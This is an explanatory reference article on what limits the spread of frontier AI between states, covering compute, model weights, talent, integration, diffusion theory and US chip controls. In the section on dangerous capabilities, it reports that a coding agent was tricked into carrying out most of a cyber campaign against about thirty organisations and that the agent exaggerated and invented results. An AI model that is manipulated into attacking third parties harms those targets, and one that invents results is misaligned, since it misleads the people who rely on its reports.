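# What limits the spread of frontier AI capabilities between states: computing power, model weights, talent or integration

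## What it means for an AI capability to spread to another state

The spread of frontier AI capabilities is a problem of international security. When one state has a dangerous AI capability, what stops another from acquiring it? Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer expert-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only US and Chinese companies produce them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

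Political scientists have also asked what limits the spread of earlier military innovations. One well-known answer, Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, is that spread depends on how much money and organizational change an innovation requires. There is no settled answer for AI, partly because "having" a capability can mean several things. It can mean training a frontier model from scratch. It can mean holding a copy of a model that someone else trained, or renting the use of one over the internet. It can also mean using a model to get a result the state wants, such as breaking into a foreign ministry's computers or repairing aircraft faster. A state can succeed at one of these and fail at the next, and it can skip training its own model altogether.

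AI use has spread much more widely than AI development. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, while two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). Many governments back their own models, but these are rarely frontier models. Switzerland trained a model called Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, which the adapted model does better than one of Meta's models. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, places Apertus and every other national model trained from scratch far behind the frontier.

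### Making and running a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, or parameter, and these numbers help determine the network's output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to make the mistakes smaller. The result is a file of learned weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

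The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the stages of developing an AI system. Developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out harmful material, which can take a lot of labour. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model by training it further on selected material and rewarding good answers, which takes fewer chips but a lot of human work. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

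Running a finished model is called inference. It happens every time someone puts a question to the model, and like training, it requires chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of training does not depend on how many people later use the model, whereas the cost of inference rises with the number of users. Inference is also more expensive for recent models because they generate long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some of their ability comes from that extra computation. A state with the weights but few chips may therefore get less out of a model than its developer does.

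To turn a model into a product, developers also add software that lets it search the web, keep notes, run programs and work through a plan. A state that wants to use a model for its own purposes has to build or buy some of this software.

Both training and inference consume compute, meaning computing power: in practice, specialised chips and the data centres that hold them. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a simple ratio:

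H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. The unit is only a rough guide because it is based on specifications, and two chips with the same peak speed can do different amounts of real work, for instance if one has slower memory. Epoch AI also counts chips on delivery, when they may not yet be installed.

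### Renting, holding and copying

Most states get frontier AI by renting it. The user sends a request to a data centre, often abroad, and receives an answer. The developer keeps the weights and can refuse requests or end the service, and its government can order it to do either.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the American developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Companies in allied countries lost the service in the middle of their work. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it would extend Mythos to governments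 and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). A state that rents a capability has it only while access lasts, so rented access is weak evidence that the capability has spread permanently.

A state that holds the weights and runs them on its own machines does not have this problem. It can get them most easily from an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a developer cannot recall open weights, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model without being monitored. However, a downloaded copy does not improve by itself, and the developer may keep its next model private.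 The other obvious way to get weights is to steal them.

Distillation falls somewhere between building a model and copying one. The developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one to imitate its answers. This requires access to the answers but not the weights, so a model's abilities can spread even if its weights are never copied. Some researchers have got strong results with as few as 1,000 examples, though they were refining existing models rather than training new ones from scratch. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a better model to imitate.

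### What makes a capability dangerous

As a working definition, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that makes whoever controls it much more able to cause large-scale harm or win a conflict. Debate between states centers on three kinds: cyber attack, help with biological weapons, and military advantage more broadly. A state needs quite different things to acquire each of them.

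Cyber attack has the clearest record of real use. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and the attackers broke into a small number of the targets. They used the model through a commercial service, without having built it or obtained its weights, and added a framework of mostly unsophisticated, open-source tools to direct it. Woodward and Rogoyski also record that the model exaggerated and invented results, so people had to check its work.

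Because models differ in quality, someone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026 acquired a cyber capability, but a much weaker one than the leading American developers had. When British and American government testers ran it against a simulated corporate network that month, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, succeeded in six or seven of ten. Another test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. The most serious outcome was being able to run any code the attacker chose, which Kimi K3 never achieved and the best closed models achieved on about twenty of the flaws.

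For biological weapons, the worry is about knowledge that general-purpose models can supply, such as details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Supplying it takes little compute. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. But making one also requires materials and equipment, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it hard to judge how much this still holds people back. If these requirements are the main obstacle, access to a better model changes less than it seems to.

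Military advantage is the broadest of the three and the hardest to define. It covers intelligence analysis, planning, logistics, weapons design and wartime cyber operations. It's also relative, because an army gains an edge from AI only if it uses AI better than its opponent does, and usually only if many people and machines use it at once.

These differences determine how much a delay matters. The usual measure of delay is the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and in a follower's. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods alone halve it about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of roughly 23 over three years. A determined state can therefore build something like last year's model, even if it can't build this year's.

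For biological weapons, reaching a fixed level of capability may be enough, even if a state reaches it late. If a certain level of help can get a novice through the hard steps, it will still do so a year later, so the lag only delays the threat. In a military contest, the follower's model may already be obsolete when it arrives. Cyber attack seems to fall between the two. Defenders who use the interval to repair their software leave less for a late model to find, but the AI-run campaigns seen so far mostly exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and many organisations will still have those next year.

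### Four candidate limits

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* concludes that very few countries could build a model to compete at the frontier, because the rest lack chips, data, skilled people or money. That is surely right, but the paper doesn't identify which shortage a state would have to fix first. It also covers only building a model. If spread includes holding and using one as well, there are four competing answers to what limits it: computing power, model weights, talent and integration.

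One view is that compute is the limit, because a state without enough chips can neither train a frontier model nor run one for many users. Others emphasise the weights, because a state that obtains them skips the most expensive part of the work. On this view, the spread of a capability depends on whether developers publish their weights, guard them or lose them. A third group stresses talent and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and pass on in person, and can't fully acquire from chips or downloaded weights. A fourth view is that the limit is integration, the work of turning a model into something that an armed force, an agency or an economy uses effectively. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, leans towards this view, arguing that for countries behind the frontier, pursuing rapid adoption can matter more than pursuing AI sovereignty.

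Each of the four can limit a state at a different stage, so they are not strictly rivals. Suppose that a middle-sized state wants its armed forces to use Kimi K3 to sort intelligence reports. It can easily get the weights, which are free to download and, at about 1.6 terabytes, fit on a portable drive. To run the model, though, the state has to load the whole file into the memory of its chips. AMD, an American chipmaker, calculates that one server with eight of its MI355X chips has room for it, at 288 gibibytes of memory per chip, or nearly 2.5 terabytes in all. One server is enough for a trial, but for regular service Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends linked groups of 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware. An entire army would presumably need many such groups. Poorer states may not get past this stage. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great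 safety equalizer for African countries* reports that African developers can obtain open models, but that the chips and cloud services needed to use them remain largely out of reach.

A state that has a model close to the frontier, the chips to run it at scale, and engineers to keep them running must still connect the model to classified networks, decide which reports it may read, and find out how often it gets things wrong. Officers have to learn when to trust a summary and when to check the original. Someone senior has to agree that a warning from the system can reach a commander without passing through the desks that used to handle it. If none of this happens, commanders will get their warnings no sooner than before.

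## Diffusion theory: cost and organizational change as limits on adopting military power

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory distinguishes owning a technology from changing how a force fights. A navy, for example, can buy an aircraft carrier without learning how to fight with one. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz defines major military innovations as large changes in the conduct of war that help leading armed forces turn their resources into power more efficiently. A new weapon counts as one only together with the practices that make it effective. He argues that how far and how fast an innovation spreads depends on the money and organizational change it requires.

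A military innovation begins to spread at what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when one state's use of it shows other states roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. The theory addresses whether other states can then acquire the innovation, but not why some want it more than others.

### The two requirements

Financial intensity is the money and other resources a state must mobilise to adopt an innovation. Most of it comes from the unit cost of hardware. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of his work, Horowitz also rates an innovation as less demanding if the technology has civilian uses, presumably because commercial customers then pay for much of its development.

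Organizational capital, a force's capacity to change its doctrine, education and training when warfare changes, is harder to measure. Horowitz compares it with the part of a company's stock-market value beyond its physical assets. Armed forces have no share price, so he estimates it from three indicators. He uses budgets to see how much a force spends on experiments, and internal documents to judge how broadly it defines its job, or critical task. He also counts the years since the country last changed regime or lost a major war, because he expects older organizations to be more rigid.

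Organizations that define their job narrowly can find it harder to adopt new ways of fighting. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) gives the example of the US Army in Vietnam, which put so much weight on overwhelming firepower that it measured success by counting bodies and found it harder to take up counterinsurgency. Older organizations also find change harder, because more of the people who can block it built their careers on the current way of fighting and would lose status if the force moved to another.

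To rate how much organizational capital an innovation requires, Horowitz looks at how much the first adopter had. A state then succeeds only if it meets both of these conditions:

money the state can mobilise ≥ money the innovation requires

organizational capital of its forces ≥ organizational capital the innovation requires

A rich state can't easily make up for a rigid army by spending more, because states can rarely turn financial capacity into organizational capacity, or the reverse, within a few years.

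An innovation's financial cost and the organizational change it requires can each be high or low, which gives four patterns of spread. If both are high, few states adopt the innovation, adoption is slow, and the first to succeed keeps its lead for a long time. If the innovation is expensive but needs little reorganization, rich states can adopt it fairly quickly while poor ones mostly can't, so states that are already strong extend their lead. If it is cheap but requires major reorganization, wealth doesn't protect the leading powers, and younger or more flexible rivals may overtake them. If both are low, almost any state that wants the innovation can adopt it, and being first brings little lasting advantage.

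Horowitz has said that organizational change is what makes an innovation dangerous to the most powerful states. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), he gave the example of blitzkrieg in the Battle of France. In 1940 both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had a new way of using them together.

None of the book's four main cases combines low cost with little organizational change. This makes the theory harder to apply to AI, because downloading published weights seems to require little of either.

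### Carriers, nuclear weapons and battleships

Horowitz uses the aircraft carrier as an example of an innovation with high financial and organizational requirements. As he recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a base for their spotter aircraft. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power.

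Other countries acquired aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese way of fighting with them hardly spread. It requires a navy to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet at the same time. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. In 2018 Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only just starting to build real competence.

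Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive, but Horowitz rates them as organizationally easy. Even a crude bomb makes a state much more powerful, and the state can threaten others without first mastering a new style of warfare. It can also spread the spending over many years. Horowitz expected the cost to fall as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience, according to a review of his book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

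The dreadnought, a type of big-gun battleship that Britain introduced in 1906, falls in the middle on both counts. It was so much better than earlier battleships that it reduced the value of existing fleets, including Britain's, which was the largest. Germany had less to rebuild or abandon, and after an initial period of inferiority it gained on Britain.

A state that can't adopt an innovation can try to counter it, become neutral, or ally with a state that already has it. Most countries try to counter aircraft carriers by buying submarines and anti-ship missiles. South Korea chose alliance, dropping its nuclear weapons programme once the United States extended its nuclear protection. A state gives up some freedom of action when it joins an alliance, and renting AI from an ally has a similar drawback, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June 2026.

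### Horowitz on AI in 2018

Horowitz acknowledged that AI did not fit his theory neatly. He had designed the theory for mature military innovations, and in 2018 no armed force had yet changed how it fought because of AI. He also saw AI as an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. He therefore reduced the theory to three questions: how AI might change the character of war, how different armed forces might use it and what in their bureaucracies might stop them, and how it will spread.

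He expected AI to change the character of war by speeding up fighting and perhaps by making the number of weapons matter more again, if swarms of cheap drones could threaten a few expensive aircraft. He contrasted two American projects to show the role of bureaucracy. Project Maven, which used image recognition to sort through drone video, was fairly easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. The X-47B was an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy chose not to develop it into an armed aircraft and instead bought a refuelling drone to support crewed jets.

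His account of how AI capabilities spread depends heavily on compute. Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of hardware, so the more compute a useful military algorithm requires, the fewer actors can create one. If compute became cheap enough, countries with advanced technology companies would acquire AI capabilities sooner. If companies in most countries still could not get enough of it, capabilities would spread only by deliberate means such as trade, agreements between governments or espionage. But a finished algorithm can spread much more easily because it is software, and running it takes far less computing power than training it.

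High training costs slow the spread of AI between states, but commercial demand speeds it up. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because businesses wanted to ship goods, and no army could keep an advantage in them for long. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market and have proved unusually hard to copy. Horowitz thought AI could follow either pattern. Image recognition has obvious civilian uses, but software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed may not. Even borrowed civilian software needs extra protection against an enemy trying to hack or fool it.

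This analysis was about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Horowitz expected narrow applications to matter most to armed forces over the following two decades. Frontier models arrived much sooner than that, and a state that has one no longer needs to create a separate algorithm for each job. This should lower the cost of each use, but it puts most of the expense into a single, very large training project.

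In 2018 he suggested that if commercial development drove military AI, companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers. Commercial development does drive it, yet only American and Chinese companies make frontier models. The cost of compute is one possible reason, though his framework can't confirm it. He was right that finished models would spread as software, since anyone can download Kimi K3, but running a model of that size is no longer a minor expense.

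### The trouble with measuring organizational capital

The main statistical test of the theory uses data on suicide bombing, since enough terrorist groups faced the choice of whether to adopt it to make a test possible. By a much-cited estimate, a suicide bomb costs about $150, so money can't explain which groups adopt the tactic. The organizational demands are considerable, though, because a group has to recruit and train people differently and loses a member in every attack.

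Horowitz studied groups active between 1968 and 2006 and found that younger ones were more likely to adopt suicide terrorism, especially among religiously motivated groups. Well-established groups such as the Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it. Contacts with other groups also mattered. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but before its 1998 embassy bombings it sent people to learn from Hezbollah.

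In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed this case and concluded that it doesn't support the theory. They argue that a group's tactical incentives, above all the need to overcome a technologically superior enemy, explain adoption better. Horowitz replied, and they continued the argument in *Authors' Response* (2015).

Much of the Gillis' critique concerns how Horowitz measured a group's age. He subtracted its founding year from 2006, regardless of how long the group survived. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year therefore scored 23, although it had no time to become bureaucratic, while a one-year group from 2005 scored 1. The Gillis also point out that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide attacks formed after 11 September 2001. Those groups may have been flexible because they were young, or they may just have formed when terrorists wanted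 to use suicide attacks, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The Gillis would rather measure a group's size, because business research finds that large firms struggle with disruptive change.

Horowitz answered that size is not part of his theory. He said the theory depends on whether a group formed before or after the tactic appeared in the early 1980s, because only the older groups had habits to unlearn. He also reran the analysis with a different measure of age. The Gillis replied that this still didn't distinguish a flexible group from one that grew up surrounded by examples to imitate, and they seem to be right. However, they do not conclude that organization is irrelevant, and in separate work they found that organizational challenges slow the spread of drone warfare.

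The Gillis also objected to Horowitz's assumption that every group had reason to consider suicide bombing, which in effect treats each group that didn't adopt it as one that couldn't. When they added a rough measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in the enemy's army, group age was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, which have little to do with tanks. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't justify his assumption. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because a government without its own frontier model may be unable to build one or may have decided that renting is good enough.

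The theory also risks circular reasoning. If the only evidence that a navy had enough organizational capital is that it adopted the innovation, then organizational capital explains nothing. Horowitz recognized this and insisted on measuring capacity before an innovation appears. An article in the Yale Review of International Studies questions whether his measures are good enough. Organizational age is ambiguous, because an old organization may be rigid or may have survived by adapting well. The measures also leave out how educated the workforce is. And the standard for success seems so high that France, with its smaller carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, doesn't meet it.

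A shortage of organizational capital is only one possible reason an army might buy access to a good model and get little from it. To test that explanation, a researcher would need to know how the army scored on experimentation, critical task and age before it bought the model, and whether armies with better scores got more from the models they bought.

### Why some nuclear projects stalled

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, gives evidence that nuclear weapons are not organizationally easy to acquire. Hymans counts 17 projects in which a state's leaders clearly decided to seek the bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have gone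 faster, since the basic science was by then widely known.

Money doesn't explain which states succeeded in building nuclear weapons either. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans shows that the states that failed were richer per person, on average, than the successful ones had been at the same stage. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched.

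Hymans attributes differences in how efficiently states build a bomb to management. Scientists and engineers work efficiently when they control their own work and decide technical questions on the evidence. A leader has much to lose by interfering in a state with strong institutions. In states that depend on one powerful man, interference is normal, and the more the leader wants the bomb, the more he meddles. Saddam Hussein's distrustful and domineering treatment of his scientists, for example, gradually destroyed their morale.

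China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting, under Mao Zedong, so it looks like a counterexample. Hymans credits the project's director, General Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise ahead of political loyalty and shielded his staff. In Hymans's account, if Nie had been merely competent, the Cultural Revolution would have begun before the bomb was ready and sent the scientists to work on farms. The case supports the claim that management matters, but it is weaker support for Hymans's larger claim that a state's institutions determine how well it manages, since China's institutions were bad and its project went well. A Carnegie Endowment (2013) review similarly distinguishes the book's convincing stories about management from its far more ambitious general theory.

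North Korea is a harder case. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), Hymans said that the Kim family's authoritarian management had greatly slowed nuclear progress, and that North Korea had shown only the bare minimum of explosive capacity. By the end of 2017, the country had tested a thermonuclear weapon and a missile able to reach another continent. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, conclude that by most academic theories, including those about regime type, it had little chance of succeeding. But Hymans claimed only that states run this way usually take much longer and fail more often, and by his own dating North Korea needed 29 years to reach its first successful test.

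Horowitz (2017) admits in *How Surprising Is North Korea's Nuclear Success?* that he, like others, had not expected it. He explains that nuclear investments accumulate. If North Korea had spent 40 years building an equivalent of HMS *Furious*, the British carrier of 1917, the ship would have been an easy target. But a bomb based on decades-old technology is still devastating, so a state can work slowly and badly and still produce a weapon that matters.

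Hymans and Horowitz can both be right because they describe different organizations. Hymans writes about the laboratories that build the bomb, which can easily fail through bad management. Horowitz's single rating for nuclear weapons does not separate these laboratories from the armed forces that receive the finished weapon, and it makes most sense for the armed forces, which have to change relatively little.

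Some nuclear projects also failed because other states bombed facilities or restricted supplies. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that such interference was decisive. It contrasts Israel, which was willing to use force against Iraq, Syria and Iran and accept the consequences, with South Korea, which was not willing to take that risk with North Korea. Hymans, by contrast, thinks that Iraq started its secret weapons project because Israel provoked it in 1981 by attacking an unfinished reactor that posed no real threat. Neither cost nor organizational capital accounts for this kind of interference, though it can raise both requirements.

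Whether investments in AI accumulate as North Korea's did depends on the capability. Help with biological weapons may still be valuable if it arrives late, as a crude nuclear bomb is. A system for planning air operations may lose more of its value with delay, which would make it more like HMS *Furious*.

### Frontier models on the two dimensions

Building, holding and using a frontier model need separate ratings, for the same reason that nuclear weapons need separate ratings for the laboratory and the armed forces. Building a model is very expensive. It requires no change in the armed forces, but it requires a laboratory where specialists can work well together. Hymans's evidence suggests that many governments would struggle to run one.

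Published weights cost a state little until many people need to use the model. A state has to steal closed weights or persuade someone to share them, and diffusion theory's two dimensions, cost and organizational change, don't measure how hard that is.

The cost and organizational change needed to adopt frontier AI depend most on how a military uses it. A hacking unit can use a model in its attacks without changing the army around it, but an army that wants to use AI to make decisions faster has to change its training, promotion and chain of command, and pay for far more compute.

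The ratings in this table are this reference's own application of the theory, not Horowitz's.

| Stage | Money required | Organizational change required | Expected pattern of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a frontier model | High | Low for the armed forces, high for a state without a well-run laboratory | A few rich states or companies; slow entry by others |
| Holding a copy of published weights | Low to store, moderate to high to run for many users | Low | Fast and wide, but only for models that developers publish |
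| Using a model in a small specialist team | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Fairly fast among groups that already have the relevant skills |
| Using a model across an armed force | High | High | Slow and uneven, with a lasting lead for whoever reorganizes first |

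## The view that computing power is the limit

States with enough money can usually buy what an expensive innovation requires, but they cannot always buy the best chips, because very few companies can make them and the US government restricts who may have them. Some analysts conclude that computing power is what keeps frontier AI from spreading, above all to China. The fullest case is *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He wrote it soon after the Trump administration loosened its chip controls in December 2025. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, so the American lead rests only on access to advanced computing power.

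McGuire points out that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint. DeepSeek could be making excuses for trailing American companies, but it is also telling Washington that US controls are working, and it has little to gain from that.

### What developers use compute for

Developers need compute to run experiments, train the final model, and serve it to users.

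The compute for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to McGuire. The cost has grown more slowly, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 at 13 billion operations per second per dollar and the H100 of 2022 at 22 billion, an improvement of about 30 per cent a year. If both trends continued, the cost of a training run would rise like this:

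growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in work per dollar = 4.2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.2 times a year

At that rate, the successor to a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 billion two years later. This rough estimate is probably too high, since developers also save money by calculating with less precise numbers. Still, if a government raised enough money for one frontier model, the price could rise severalfold before its data centre was ready.

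The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If training runs kept growing 4.2 times a year, the largest would take up a rising share of new chips. A state with a fixed share of the supply would then fall further behind the frontier every year, even if its own stock grew quickly.

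Before the final run, researchers test changes to the model, its data and its training on a smaller scale, and many of the changes don't help. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas at once, and at closer to full size. A follower therefore has to spend more than the cost of the final run, unless it can copy the results of other people's experiments. Talent and compute are also hard to separate, because a good researcher without chips can't find out which of her ideas work.

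A developer without enough chips to serve its model has to accept fewer users or give each of them less computation. A state has the same problem if it wants to run thousands of copies of a model to look for software flaws or read intercepted messages. This limit applies even to states that never train a model.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Researchers can publish ideas or take them to a new job, but chips have to be made in a factory and usually shipped across a border, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman. The Taipei reporter 何 (2026) writes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips.

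The supply chain is narrowest at two points, lithography and high-bandwidth memory. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and a finer pattern fits more transistors into the same space. One Dutch company, ASML, makes almost all of the advanced machines, and the United States and its allies keep the best ones out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can partly compensate by printing each layer in several passes on older machines, but this is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will fit into Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). A larger share of SMIC's chips is also defective. Reports in 2025 put its share of working chips below 50 per cent, compared with 90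 per cent at TSMC for the same type of process.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was producing very little of it at the start of 2026. Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, therefore seems to have built one version of its new Ascend 950 with slower, more ordinary memory. That version has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's best chip from the previous year.

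These narrow points are easier to watch than a research field, but restricted technology still gets through them. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. When analysts took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

### How much compute each side has

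Because packaging is so concentrated in Taiwan, Epoch AI can use customs records to trace where chips go. On this basis, it puts the American share of computing power since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. 何 reports that the American share of new computing power was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18 per cent when measured by number of chips, because it relies on weaker chips. All these shares are based on where the chips are, so they don't show who is renting them.

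To estimate Huawei's output in 2026, Epoch AI worked out how much memory the company could get from each source, and from that how many chips it could finish. The result was 1.5 million chips, about a third of which depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent

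Huawei's share is 6 per cent at the top of the estimated range. The United States also has suppliers other than Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will probably make all year.

McGuire had expected something similar. He thought Huawei would make about 400,000 chips in 2025 and treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI now thinks it made 800,000. His conclusion still held, because even in that scenario Huawei would have only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026.

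The outlook to 2028 depends on memory and on how much computing each chip does with it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei by then, if Huawei has only Chinese supplies, and to get 9 times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Together, these differences would leave Huawei with about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei could also smuggle in ten times its domestic supply, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but still only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

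China's largest data centres are also smaller than America's, which matters because training is easiest when all the chips are in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the biggest in China, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only months, so a large gap in compute does not produce an equally large gap in ability.

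American policy may not explain the whole gap in compute. McGuire notes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and says the main reason is that the Chinese companies can't get chips. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. With so much less revenue, they might buy fewer chips even if sales to them were unrestricted.

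### American chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, introduced the first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and barred China from buying AI chips at least as capable as the A100. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that stayed below the limits. BIS tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies outside China, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, so Chinese companies cannot legally avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more manufacturing equipment to the controls.

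The Biden administration's last rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy towards China then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. China had already imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, for almost $18 billion. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

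On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. BIS now judges applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers, and must show that American orders won't suffer. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

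BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to US House committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips reached China.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, provided Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect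 access* (2026). US officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending Nvidia chips to China.

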